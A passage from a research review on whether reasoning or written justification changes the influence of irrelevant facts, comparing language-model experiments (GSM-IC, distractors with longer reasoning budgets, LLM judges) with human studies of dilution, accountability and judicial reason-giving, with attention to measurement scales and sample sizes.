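
$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}-\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=2.94-2.20=0.75$$

By this measure, reasoning nearly doubles the harm. The error rate also increases proportionally more with reasoning, where it doubles from 5% to 10%, than under direct answering, where it rises by a fifth, from 50% to 60%.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show the same reversal with simulated data on a company's mentoring programme. Mentoring cuts the resignation rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff. The reduction is much larger for on-site staff in percentage points, but larger for remote staff in log-odds or as a proportion of the starting rate. They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations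 as possible should compare the reductions in percentage points.

By the same argument, someone who uses a model's verdicts and wants to know how many more will be wrong should use percentage points. Log-odds are better for measuring how much weight a fact received, at least when the verdict is a probability. Under Bayes' rule, a fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so it shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. A model that moves from 50% to 40% has treated the irrelevant fact as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.67. A model that moves from 95% to 90% has given the fact more weight, because its ratio is 0.47.

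Accuracy is harder to interpret, because it is the share of right answers over many questions. Using its log-odds to measure reliance assumes that a hidden continuous quantity lies behind each right or wrong answer. Rohrer and Arslan point out that researchers rarely state this assumption.

Some interactions remain whatever scale is used. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, calls an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear. The example above is removable. An interaction isn't removable if the effects point in opposite directions, as when irrelevant text lowers direct accuracy from 50% to 40% but raises accuracy with reasoning from 80% to 85%. The scale also doesn't matter if reasoning eliminates the effect completely, because averages that are equal on one scale are equal on every scale. In all other cases, experimenters should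 report the four averages so that readers can calculate the interaction on whichever scale they need.

### Random changes, ceilings and small samples

Models sometimes change their verdict when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, was set to zero, which should make the output repeatable. Two runs on the same pair still disagreed 6.4% of the time on average, and the model gave the same verdict all ten times on only 80% of the pairs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut such changes from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

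These random changes can produce a false interaction if the experimenter measures flip rates. Two independent runs of a model that answers yes with probability *p* disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If a model answers yes 98% of the time under direct answering and 90% of the time with reasoning, and the tennis changes neither rate, comparing one run with the tennis and one without would still give an expected flip rate of about 4% under direct answering and 18% with reasoning. Reasoning would then appear to have made the model much more sensitive to the tennis.

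Reasoning can also make verdicts steadier. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that models judging other models' answers were generally less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the random flip rate separately with and without explanations, by running the unchanged prompt twice in each condition.

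Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good substitute. Evan Miller advises against it unless the experimenter wants to study the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour and can add variance between questions. It also hides some effects and exaggerates others. If the tennis lowers the probability of a yes from 90% to 60%, the model still says yes at zero temperature, but a drop from 52% to 48% changes its answer to no. For direct answers, Miller recommends reading the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling one. When the model reasons before answering, the experimenter has to sample several complete replies and average their answers.

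A rating scale's ceiling can also hide a detail's influence. Suppose a model rates blame from 1 to 7, and a sympathetic detail about the victim raises the rating from 5 to 6 under direct answering. If reasoning brings the rating to 7 even without the detail, the detail can't raise it further, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that reasoning made the model immune. Rohrer and Arslan show in simulations that bounded scales can create spurious interactions, and that statistical models designed for such scales can remove them. Choosing items whose ratings fall near the middle of the scale in both conditions also helps.

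Repeated calls can make a small experiment look large. Kraishan made 12,350 calls, but on only 30 items, five for each type of bias. Kraishan treated the item as the unit of analysis, so a test of one bias rested on five independent observations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating repeated replies as independent participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. In one of Miller's examples, with right-or-wrong scores and questions spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, six replies per question remove more than half of the variance, but unlimited replies would remove only two-thirds. Reducing the variance much further requires more questions.

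Detecting an interaction takes especially many questions. If reasoning halves the effect of an irrelevant fact, the interaction is half the size of the original effect. Its estimate also combines four noisy averages instead of two, which doubles the variance if the averages are independent and equally noisy. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the original effect then takes eight times as many questions per condition. An experiment with just enough questions to show that the tennis matters is therefore unlikely to show that reasoning halves its effect.

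### Reasoning and format in the comparison condition

If a share *w* of the replies meant to be direct contain reasoning and behave like replies in the chain-of-thought condition, the measured interaction shrinks to 1 − *w* of its true size. With *w* at 40%, a true interaction of 10 points would be measured as 6. Ariel and colleagues used the same approximation for gains in accuracy, with *w* as the share of long replies. It removed most of the disagreement between requested and forced direct answers on competition mathematics but didn't help on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, because many long replies there were just long names.

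They also found that models wrote long replies more often on harder mathematics questions. If irrelevant facts make a question harder, the model may reason in the direct condition only when those facts are present. Experimenters should therefore compare reply lengths in all four conditions.

Direct answers and reasoned answers often also differ in format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that answering in JSON, a structured data format, lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's smaller Haiku model by 36 points, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in every format. A required format can also help. In *The Format Tax* (2026), one open model answered 16% of logic puzzles with quick guesses when it could write freely, and a format with a compulsory reasoning field prevented this. Comparing single-letter answers with structured replies may therefore measure the effect of the format more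 than the effect of the reasoning.

Unusable replies add to the problem. Kraishan excluded 7.2% of one Qwen model's replies, mostly because the model had written a raw quantity instead of the requested option number. The excluded replies were concentrated in the items with an arbitrary number in the prompt. When exclusions fall mainly in one condition, the remaining replies no longer cover the same items in the same proportions, so experimenters need to report exclusions for each condition.

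### Why long reasoning may be a symptom

Some researchers let the model reason freely and then compare its short replies with its long ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra reasoning, because the model determines the length of each reply after reading the question. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that models wrote up to 2.9 times as much on hard mathematics questions as on easier ones. Long replies will therefore contain more errors even if the extra reasoning does no harm.

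Comparing replies to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. Even then, correct replies tended to be shorter, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same in mathematics and science. But a model may write more because it made a mistake early on. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) leaves open whether length causes errors or reflects difficulty. The same doubt applies to irrelevant facts, since a model that has begun to use the detail about tennis may need more words to fit it in.

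In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the length of a reply made little difference to accuracy on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved sometimes, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct reply, and lower for shorter and longer replies.

Assigning the token budget at random avoids the problem, as long as the experimenter compares replies by the budget assigned. Kraishan instead related bias to the number of tokens used. That is reasonable for Claude, which used more tokens when its budget was larger. But for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, much of the variation in token use came from the models themselves, so this analysis has the same problem as sorting replies by length.

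### Experiments with a condition missing

A study that adds irrelevant facts to a reasoning model's prompts, but doesn't also test the model answering directly, can show that the model relies on such facts even when it reasons. That would refute the claim that reasoning makes models immune to them. The study can also show which facts have the most influence, but not whether reasoning increased or decreased that influence. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90% when the facts are added, it might have fallen by 20 points with direct answers, or not at all. Taking the direct-answer figure from another paper is risky because its questions, wording and scoring may differ.

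The experiments on gambles and housing, by contrast, compare explained with unexplained choices but don't add or remove an irrelevant fact within each condition. They show that asking for reasons can change verdicts, but not whether it changes how much irrelevant evidence affects them.

On flagship models, comparing low effort with high effort can show whether additional reasoning changes the influence of the tennis. If the model finishes considering the tennis within its first hundred tokens of reasoning, both settings will give the same result, and the comparison won't show whether those tokens increased its influence, reduced it or left it unchanged.

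## What justification does to human judgement

Psychologists ran the crossed design on people decades before anyone could run it on language models. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley tested half of it in 1981. They asked people to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and people drew strong conclusions from that fact alone. Those who also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, predicted grades closer to the average, sometimes much closer.

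Tetlock and Boettger tested the effect of justification by warning some participants that they would have to explain their judgements. Their 160 undergraduates predicted Robert's grades and rated how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to be a child abuser. They rated David on an 11-point scale, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. The incriminating facts were that he had sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem. The reassuring facts were that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school. The neutral facts, which had to pass the same 80% test as Robert's tennis, included an IQ of 110, a skiing injury and a liking for jokes.

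Each scenario had 16 groups of ten people. Half the groups read diagnostic evidence that pointed up, and half read diagnostic evidence that pointed down. Some groups read nothing else, some also read neutral facts, some read further evidence for the same conclusion, and some read evidence against it. Half the participants learned before seeing any evidence that researchers would interview them afterwards about the kinds of information people use to form impressions, and they signed a form allowing the interview to be taped. The experimenter assured the rest that their answers were confidential and untraceable.

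Upward and downward evidence produced nearly symmetrical results, so Tetlock and Boettger combined the two and measured each prediction's distance from the midpoint (3.0 for grades and 6 for abuse). The table shows the average distances.

| Evidence supplied | Grades, no interview | Grades, interview expected | Abuse, no interview | Abuse, interview expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic facts only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
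| Neutral facts added | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Supporting facts added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Opposing facts added | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

In the grades task, neutral facts cut the distance by 45% among people who expected no interview and by 82% among those who expected one. In the abuse task, the cuts were 38% and 82%. For a student who studies three hours a week, this is like raising the predicted average from 2.4 to 2.7 when people expect no interview, and to 2.9 when they expect one.

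No change of scale could remove this interaction, because accountable participants started slightly further from the midpoint and finished closer to it. However, each figure in the table averages only 20 people, and both interactions only narrowly pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Sixteen groups of ten account for all 160 participants, so the same people must have judged both Robert and David, which means the abuse task isn't an independent confirmation.

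### Caution or overinterpretation

Tetlock and Boettger included the extra conditions partly to test whether people who expect an interview avoid bold predictions because moderate ones are easier to defend. If so, accountable participants should have moved towards the midpoint whatever the evidence. But they were no more moderate than the others when they read only diagnostic facts, and they were more extreme when they had extra facts supporting the same conclusion. Expecting an interview did lower the confidence they reported in their predictions in both tasks.

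Expecting to justify their judgements also seems to have made participants use whatever information they had. Among accountable participants, neutral facts about Robert reduced the distance to 0.11, almost as far as real evidence against the first impression did (0.075). In the abuse task, people who expected no interview distinguished sharply between neutral and opposing facts (1.45 versus 0.15), while the accountable group barely distinguished them (0.45 versus 0.25).

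Before predicting, all participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, and these notes show how the accountable ones used the neutral facts. One participant read that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months and inferred that he was emotionally unstable, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that his cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality. A third thought that playing sport occasionally meant he had a lot of energy, which would help him. Tetlock and Boettger describe this as overinterpretation, "often to the point of implausibility".

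Two coders scored each page for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A page scores low if it pursues a single theme, and higher if it considers different interpretations and connects them. In the grades task, accountability raised the average from 1.50 to 2.10 when people were also given neutral facts, but made no difference when they knew only the hours of study. One coder knew the hypotheses, but the two agreed closely.

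The evidence that complex thinking caused the extra dilution is weak. If it did, holding complexity constant statistically should remove the link between accountability and moderation. Among people who read neutral facts about Robert, the correlation between accountability and extremity went from −0.36 to −0.21 after this adjustment. For David, it went from −0.35 to −0.23. The adjusted correlations are no longer statistically significant, but a sample of 40 people is too small to show that they are zero. The interaction remained significant after the adjustment in the grades task and narrowly missed significance in the abuse task. Tetlock and Boettger call this "at most moderate support". They measured complexity rather than assigning it, so something else that accountability increases, such as effort, could have caused both the complex writing and the moderate predictions. Among people who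 expected no interview, complexity had no clear connection with dilution.

Every participant wrote down their thoughts first and only the expectation of an interview varied, so the experiment doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. The 45% cut in the grades task comes from people who had just spent five minutes writing about Robert in private. Writing therefore didn't prevent dilution, but there is no way to tell whether it reduced or increased dilution. The content of the warning may also matter, because people who expect questions about the types of information they use have a reason to use several types. The conversational objection may also apply more strongly to people who expect a conversation about the evidence.

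### Does dilution replicate?

*Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the grades task with 796 people. The study followed a plan registered in advance and used similar material, including the student who describes himself as cheerful. Some people read only diagnostic information, which suggested either high or low grades, and others also read neutral facts. The neutral facts did not make predictions less extreme. Tetlock and Boettger's corresponding comparison, among people who expected no interview, had 40 participants.

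One possible explanation is that the effect depends on which neutral facts the experimenter picks, as Peters and Rothbart found. Highhouse and colleagues used stimulus sampling, drawing on a range of materials rather than a single set, so one unlucky choice of facts can't explain their result, but a mixture of facts with opposing effects still could.

The evidence for dilution is stronger in moral judgement. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies with 2,535 participants, who judged both good and bad characters less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant information. The effect was more robust for bad characters. The experiments ruled out the explanation that a few ordinary details make a wrongdoer seem more human and so more forgivable.

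Both projects tested for dilution, but not whether accountability magnifies it. The evidence for the 1989 interaction therefore still comes from small groups, and half of it comes from a task on which a much larger experiment has since found no dilution. The interaction could still be real, since accountability might produce dilution among people who would otherwise ignore the detail about tennis. But the 82% figure is not a settled fact about people.

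### Auditors, forecasters and poisonous bugs

Auditors are a natural group to test, because they read large files in which most of the material doesn't matter and then have to defend their conclusions. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) reports that earlier studies found dilution in auditors' judgements, but no effect of accountability on its size. The paper's own experiment with internal auditors also found dilution, but accountability affected both how often it occurred and how large it was. The level of the organisation to which the auditors expected to report made no significant difference. An effect of accountability may be hard to detect in auditors, because people whose work is always reviewed may feel accountable whatever the experimenter tells them.

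What people expect to be questioned about may also matter. Process accountability means having to defend how one reached a judgement, and outcome accountability means having to answer for whether it turned out right. The interview in the 1989 experiment was about process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two kinds in 1996. According to the summary in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, people accountable for process considered irrelevant information more often. This fits the 1989 account of people using everything, but they were no less accurate for it. In one experiment their calibration improved, so their stated probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. In the other, they became better at telling apart cases that would turn out differently.

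Hoffmann and colleagues ran two experiments in which people learned to estimate how toxic a drawn bug was from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of its spots. Over 250 practice trials, one group had to justify 20 randomly chosen estimates so that somebody else could reproduce them. In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features combined by multiplication, which people handle best by remembering similar bugs. The researchers expected justification to hurt here by pushing people towards explicit rules. In the second, with 110 people, the features added up, and they expected justification to help. In later tests, the justifying groups made errors of about 6.2 units on a 50-unit scale, against 5.5 and 5.8 for the groups with no such task, but the analysis favoured the view that justification made no difference. The only effect was that people were slightly less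 confident in an estimate they had just justified.

This is good evidence against the idea that asking for reasons reliably changes how people judge. It is weaker evidence about irrelevant facts, because every feature of the bugs mattered to some degree. People also wrote each justification after making the estimate, so the writing could not influence that estimate, although they knew a justification might be required on any trial. Many of the justifications were superficial. Ashton's studies of accounting decisions in the early 1990s, which Hoffmann and colleagues also describe, found that stating reasons could improve accuracy even without social pressure.

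Researchers used to regard outcome accountability as the harmful kind, and several experiments found that people accountable for process judged more accurately. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most of these experiments lacked a group with no accountability, so the difference may have arisen because outcome accountability reduced accuracy rather than because process accountability improved it. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability, or to none, and found long-term benefits of outcome accountability. Someone who predicts Robert's grades once and never sees them can't find out that a favourite clue is worthless, as a forecaster with months of feedback can.

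### Judges who write their reasons

Judges say an opinion "won't write" when a conclusion that seemed sound in their heads looks unbalanced on paper, which is one way that giving reasons might remove a bias. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this with serving judges in China. In the first study, some judges were exposed to a stimulus that gave them negative feelings towards the defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding the case, while others decided straight away. The stimulus had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote first.

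This is close to the crossed design, but it uses an extraneous factor in place of the tennis and varies whether judges write reasons, which Tetlock and Boettger did not do. It is the best human evidence that giving reasons before a verdict can reduce the influence of something irrelevant. But Liu's second study makes it less certain that writing causes the reduction. Making judges deliberate for a fixed period before deciding had a similar effect, so having to stop and think may be enough.

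In the third study, judges had someone else write their reasons, much as some judges leave their opinions to law clerks, and this reinforced the bias. A judge who knows that someone else will find the arguments doesn't have to discover that there are none. Requiring reasons for every decision could therefore have opposite effects, depending on who writes them.

Even judges who write their own opinions may find arguments for a biased decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) examined how Chinese judges justify decisions influenced by facts outside the law. In one case, a landlord had delayed a tenant's move-in date, and judges awarded the tenant more compensation when the landlord had a bad character. Judges rarely admit to such influences. Liu and Li found that they instead interpreted legal concepts strategically, adjusted whether a law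 applied, asserted or denied that one thing had caused another or that someone could have foreseen it, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. These are all legitimate steps in a legal argument, so readers of the opinion would have trouble spotting the bias.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Liu found that writing reduced the irrelevant stimulus's effect on decisions but did not necessarily eliminate it. Liu and Li described the reasons judges give when an influence remains. A persuasive opinion is therefore poor evidence that its author ignored the landlord's character, even if having to write opinions makes judges less biased on average.

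Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, ran four preregistered experiments on cases in which a formal legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. Giving written reasons made judges lean towards the formal rule. This counts as less reliance on extraneous factors if the rule should settle the matter, but as neglect of relevant factors if courts ought to soften harsh rules. Giving reasons seems to favour considerations that are easy to state in the accepted vocabulary, and whether this is an improvement depends on how good that vocabulary is.

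A Swedish experiment by Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, found much smaller effects than Liu did. The researchers sent questionnaires to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges. They described an assault trial in which a witness had recently served two years for weapons offences, and asked how much this counted against his credibility. In half the questionnaires, they told the judge to give reasons on both sides before answering.

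Among professional judges, 79% of those who gave reasons said the conviction didn't matter, compared with 76% of those who answered directly. Seven of the 143 who answered directly thought it counted clearly or strongly against him, and none of the 96 who gave reasons did. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that giving reasons had reduced the weight of the conviction, and they call this weak evidence. For lay judges, who gave the conviction more weight to begin with, the probability was only 38%.

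Most judges had already dismissed the conviction, so there was little bias to remove. The two groups of professionals may also have differed from the start. Fewer judges returned the longer questionnaire, and Zenker and colleagues dropped those who returned it without reasons, so the remaining group may have been unusually conscientious. Finally, the judges were asked how relevant they thought the conviction was, and a judge who ticked "does not affect" could still have been influenced by it and believed the witness a little less.

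Accountability also seems to have helped with unrelated anger, whose effect it weakened in the 1998 experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock. Tetlock was an author of both this study and the one on Robert, and the accountability was similar, so the opposite results suggest that the kind of irrelevant influence matters. People can cite the tennis as a reason for their judgement, but if they notice that they are angry, they can't cite that as a reason for a heavier punishment.

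### Analytic thinking and the identified victim

For years, charitable giving seemed to be a case in which careful thought removes the influence of an irrelevant fact. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people five dollars for a survey on an unrelated subject and then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of people. In the first of four studies, with 121 people, half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Those who hadn't read the lesson gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims, while those who had read it gave $1.36 and $1.26.

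The lesson closed the gap, but only by reducing what people gave to Rokia. It said that people give "more" to identified victims, which participants might have read as "too much". The second study therefore compared this wording with one that said people react less strongly to statistics, and found no difference. In the third, people who read about Rokia and the statistics together gave $1.43, while those who read about Rokia alone gave $2.38.

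The fourth study, with 165 people, is the most relevant here because it changed how people were thinking without teaching them anything about victims. One group did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. The other answered questions about feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". The arithmetic group gave Rokia $1.19 on average and the feelings group gave her $2.34, while donations to statistical victims hardly differed between the groups. Nobody in either group had to justify anything, so this is evidence about the effect of an analytic frame of mind rather than of giving reasons.

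*Thinking, good and bad?* (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern when comparing donations to one sick child with donations to eight. Israeli students given no instructions promised an average of 65 shekels out of a possible 100 to the single child and 39 to the group. Telling people to rely only on rational considerations reduced the average for the single child to about 50. Asking them to rate the importance of empathy, the number of children and two other considerations reduced it to about 44. Neither instruction led people to promise significantly more to eight children than to one. Careful thought seems to have weakened the preference for a single child without making people give more weight to the number of children, the fact that should have counted.

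But the original preference for identified victims may not exist. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the work of Small and colleagues and found no such preference, with an estimated effect of zero to three decimal places. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely replicated another well-known study, using 2,003 participants, and also found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects had estimated a weak correlation of 0.05. Feldman, who worked on both replications, notes that a reanalysis corrected for publication bias put the correlation at 0.002.

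The identified victim effect is no longer a reliable example of careful thought removing a bias. If naming a victim doesn't usually increase donations, deliberation has no bias to correct, and the gap that closed in 2006 may have been partly due to chance. The results from Israel compare one child with eight, so these replications don't refute them directly, but the group that decided without instructions had only 84 people.

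### When justification helps and when it harms

Before they studied dilution, Tetlock and his colleagues had mostly found that accountability improves judgement. It stopped people from giving too much weight to the evidence they read first in a legal case. It made them less inclined to explain an essay by its writer's opinions when the situation explained it just as well. It also reduced overconfidence when people predicted answers to a personality test. In all three experiments, people erred because they settled on a conclusion too early or neglected something that mattered, so considering more of the evidence helped. Only one fact about Robert is useful, so considering more of the evidence makes judgement worse. This is Tetlock and Boettger's explanation, and it fits their results well, but the mediation evidence is too weak to prove it.

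The effect probably also depends on whether the irrelevant influence can serve as an argument. Dislike of a defendant and leftover anger are hard to defend in a legal opinion. Robert's tennis is easier to use because it can be presented as a sign of energy or discipline, which sounds like a proper reason. This would explain why accountability or reason-writing reduced the influence of dislike and anger but magnified that of the tennis. It remains a guess, since the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and instructions, and Liu and Li's judges did turn a landlord's bad character into legal argument.

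Tetlock and Boettger note that accountability encourages self-criticism when people learn of it before they see the evidence, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. Someone who has already decided, or who knows what the audience wants to hear, has less reason to look for objections. In Liu's first study, participants gave their reasons before deciding, whereas those who made the bug estimates justified them afterwards, which changed little except their confidence.

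Different forms of justification suit different errors. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to judge policies. Some had to give reasons, some to estimate costs and benefits, and some to do both. Giving reasons had almost no effect on people's tendency to favour a policy because it came from their own party, while weighing costs and benefits reduced it significantly. Giving reasons did somewhat better at getting people to consider the size of a policy's effects. Chen and Libgober suggest that giving reasons works about as well as cost-benefit analysis when a bias comes from a quick emotional reaction, but less well when the bias distorts how people evaluate evidence. If so, giving reasons should do little to correct someone who has already decided that tennis is evidence of discipline.

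A more direct remedy is to tell people to separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried this in three experiments with 259 people, and it did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants removed the irrelevant items before judging. Someone predicting Robert's grades may therefore need to cross out the tennis as well as recognise that it is irrelevant.

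## Irrelevant facts that favour no answer

Nobody knows exactly what Robert's grade average should be, so it is hard to prove that the detail about tennis made a prediction worse. Arithmetic problems avoid this difficulty because they have known answers. If a model solves a problem but fails once someone adds a sentence that leaves the answer unchanged, the added sentence probably caused the failure. Most experiments of this kind test only models that reason before answering, so they measure sensitivity to irrelevant text but not whether reasoning changes that sensitivity. A few also test models that answer directly.

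### School problems with one extra sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, a test built from 100 GSM8K problems by adding one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. The researchers used templates to vary the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its number, producing 58,052 versions. They checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers, then tested models on a sample of 4,000.

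The table shows the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order. In program prompting, it writes Python code for a computer to run.

| Method | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence added | Sentence added, with permission to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
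| "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 80.6% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |

For the last column, Shi and colleagues told the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". This helped every method but recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy. A worked example containing an irrelevant sentence helped chain-of-thought prompting about as much. Taking the most common answer from 20 attempts helped more, raising its accuracy to 88.1%. This means that for many of the problems the model got wrong on a single attempt, the correct answer was still its most common one. Irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic lowered accuracy the most. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one.

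Chain-of-thought prompting solved only 6% of the problems under every added sentence tested. This is a strict standard, because each problem had about 40 versions, and a model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 13% of the problems. Shi and colleagues had also chosen problems that at least one of their methods could already solve, so any change of wording might have lowered the scores a little.

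All four methods have the model write out its reasoning, so GSM-IC measured sensitivity to irrelevant text only when models reasoned. A direct-answering condition would have been hard to interpret, because models of that generation solved so few of these problems without reasoning that irrelevant text could hardly have lowered their scores.

By 2025, leading models did well on this test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the hardest GSM-IC sentences, which shared the problem's topic and people and contained a plausible number. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini remained highly accurate on problems containing these sentences, however long they reasoned.

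Some small models still struggle when there is enough irrelevant material. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests models on a four-step deduction hidden among irrelevant rules. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model, scored 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. Several models not trained to reason also stayed reliable, so such training doesn't guarantee an advantage. The models differ in more than their reasoning, and the test doesn't measure whether reasoning changes the effect of irrelevant rules.

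### Counting two pieces of fruit

Gema and colleagues looked for text that still distracted reasoning models by combining a trivial question with elaborate distractors. A typical prompt begins with the statement that you have an apple and an orange, continues with one to five distracting passages, and ends with the question of how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. One version uses mathematical passages, such as statements about probabilities, and the other uses snippets of Python code. Each version has 2,500 questions.

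They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they set a budget in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. For a condition without reasoning, they turned reasoning off in the Claude models and gave the open models an empty reasoning section. They couldn't turn it off in OpenAI's models, so they ran those models at low, medium and high effort. In the second, they set no budget, collected five replies to each question and sorted them by length. The table shows the results for the mathematical passages.

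| Model | With a larger assigned budget | In longer replies to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| o3-mini and o3 | Near-perfect throughout | Near-perfect, with a slight fall for o3 |
| o4-mini | More accurate when there were several distractors | Less accurate when there were several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | More accurate with a little reasoning, then level | Less accurate |
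| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Much less accurate |

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning, and to about 80% on the version with Python code. OpenAI's models improved with larger reasoning budgets on the Python version, but scored lower than Claude Opus 4 even after its decline. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most steeply, from 70% in its shortest replies to 30% in its longest when the question included five mathematical distractors.

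Telling a model to use its whole budget could itself cause errors, because a model that has already counted two fruits must find something else to write about. Gema and colleagues therefore also tested models after telling them they didn't need to use the whole budget. On the mathematical version, the Claude models still became less accurate with larger budgets.

The main experiment always included at least one distractor, so it lacks the no-distractor condition that the crossed design requires. Another experiment partly fills this gap by replacing the mathematics and code with passages about AI alignment, cognitive biases or the philosophy of perception. Accuracy stayed near-perfect at every reasoning length, dropping by about two points at most, so long reasoning doesn't by itself stop a model from counting to two. The mathematical passages did almost no harm to the Claude models' accuracy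 when they answered directly but clearly reduced it when they reasoned, which is close to a measured interaction.

Gema and colleagues conclude that models can dismiss distractors from domains unrelated to the question. But this doesn't explain why Python code did harm and philosophy didn't, since both are about equally unrelated to fruit. The harmful passages may be the ones that contain something to calculate or run. One of the harmless passages stated that most models agree on a total of four, which was wrong, so a wrong number alone was not enough to distract them.

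They also gave models a version of Robert's problem. The models predicted the grades of 500 real students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. Study time had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades, a far higher correlation than the other facts had. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time. With larger reasoning budgets, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also got worse, while Qwen3-32B improved and several others showed no clear trend. Showing the models 8 or 16 other students with their grades removed the decline for every model except o3-mini.

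This experiment never removed a fact from the description, but sleep varies from student to student, so its correlation with the predictions shows roughly how much it influenced them at each budget. Sleep is a less certain example of irrelevant evidence than tennis, since someone without the data could reasonably expect sleep to affect grades. The results therefore show that reasoning can shift a model from strong evidence towards weak evidence that offers a plausible explanation.

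### Stray documents and medical notes

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) used distractors closer to those in everyday work. They gave seven reasoning models 2,766 questions from eleven benchmarks, in areas including document search, mathematics, science, social bias and customer service. They tested each question alone, with random documents, with a random chat history, and with a "hard" distractor that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

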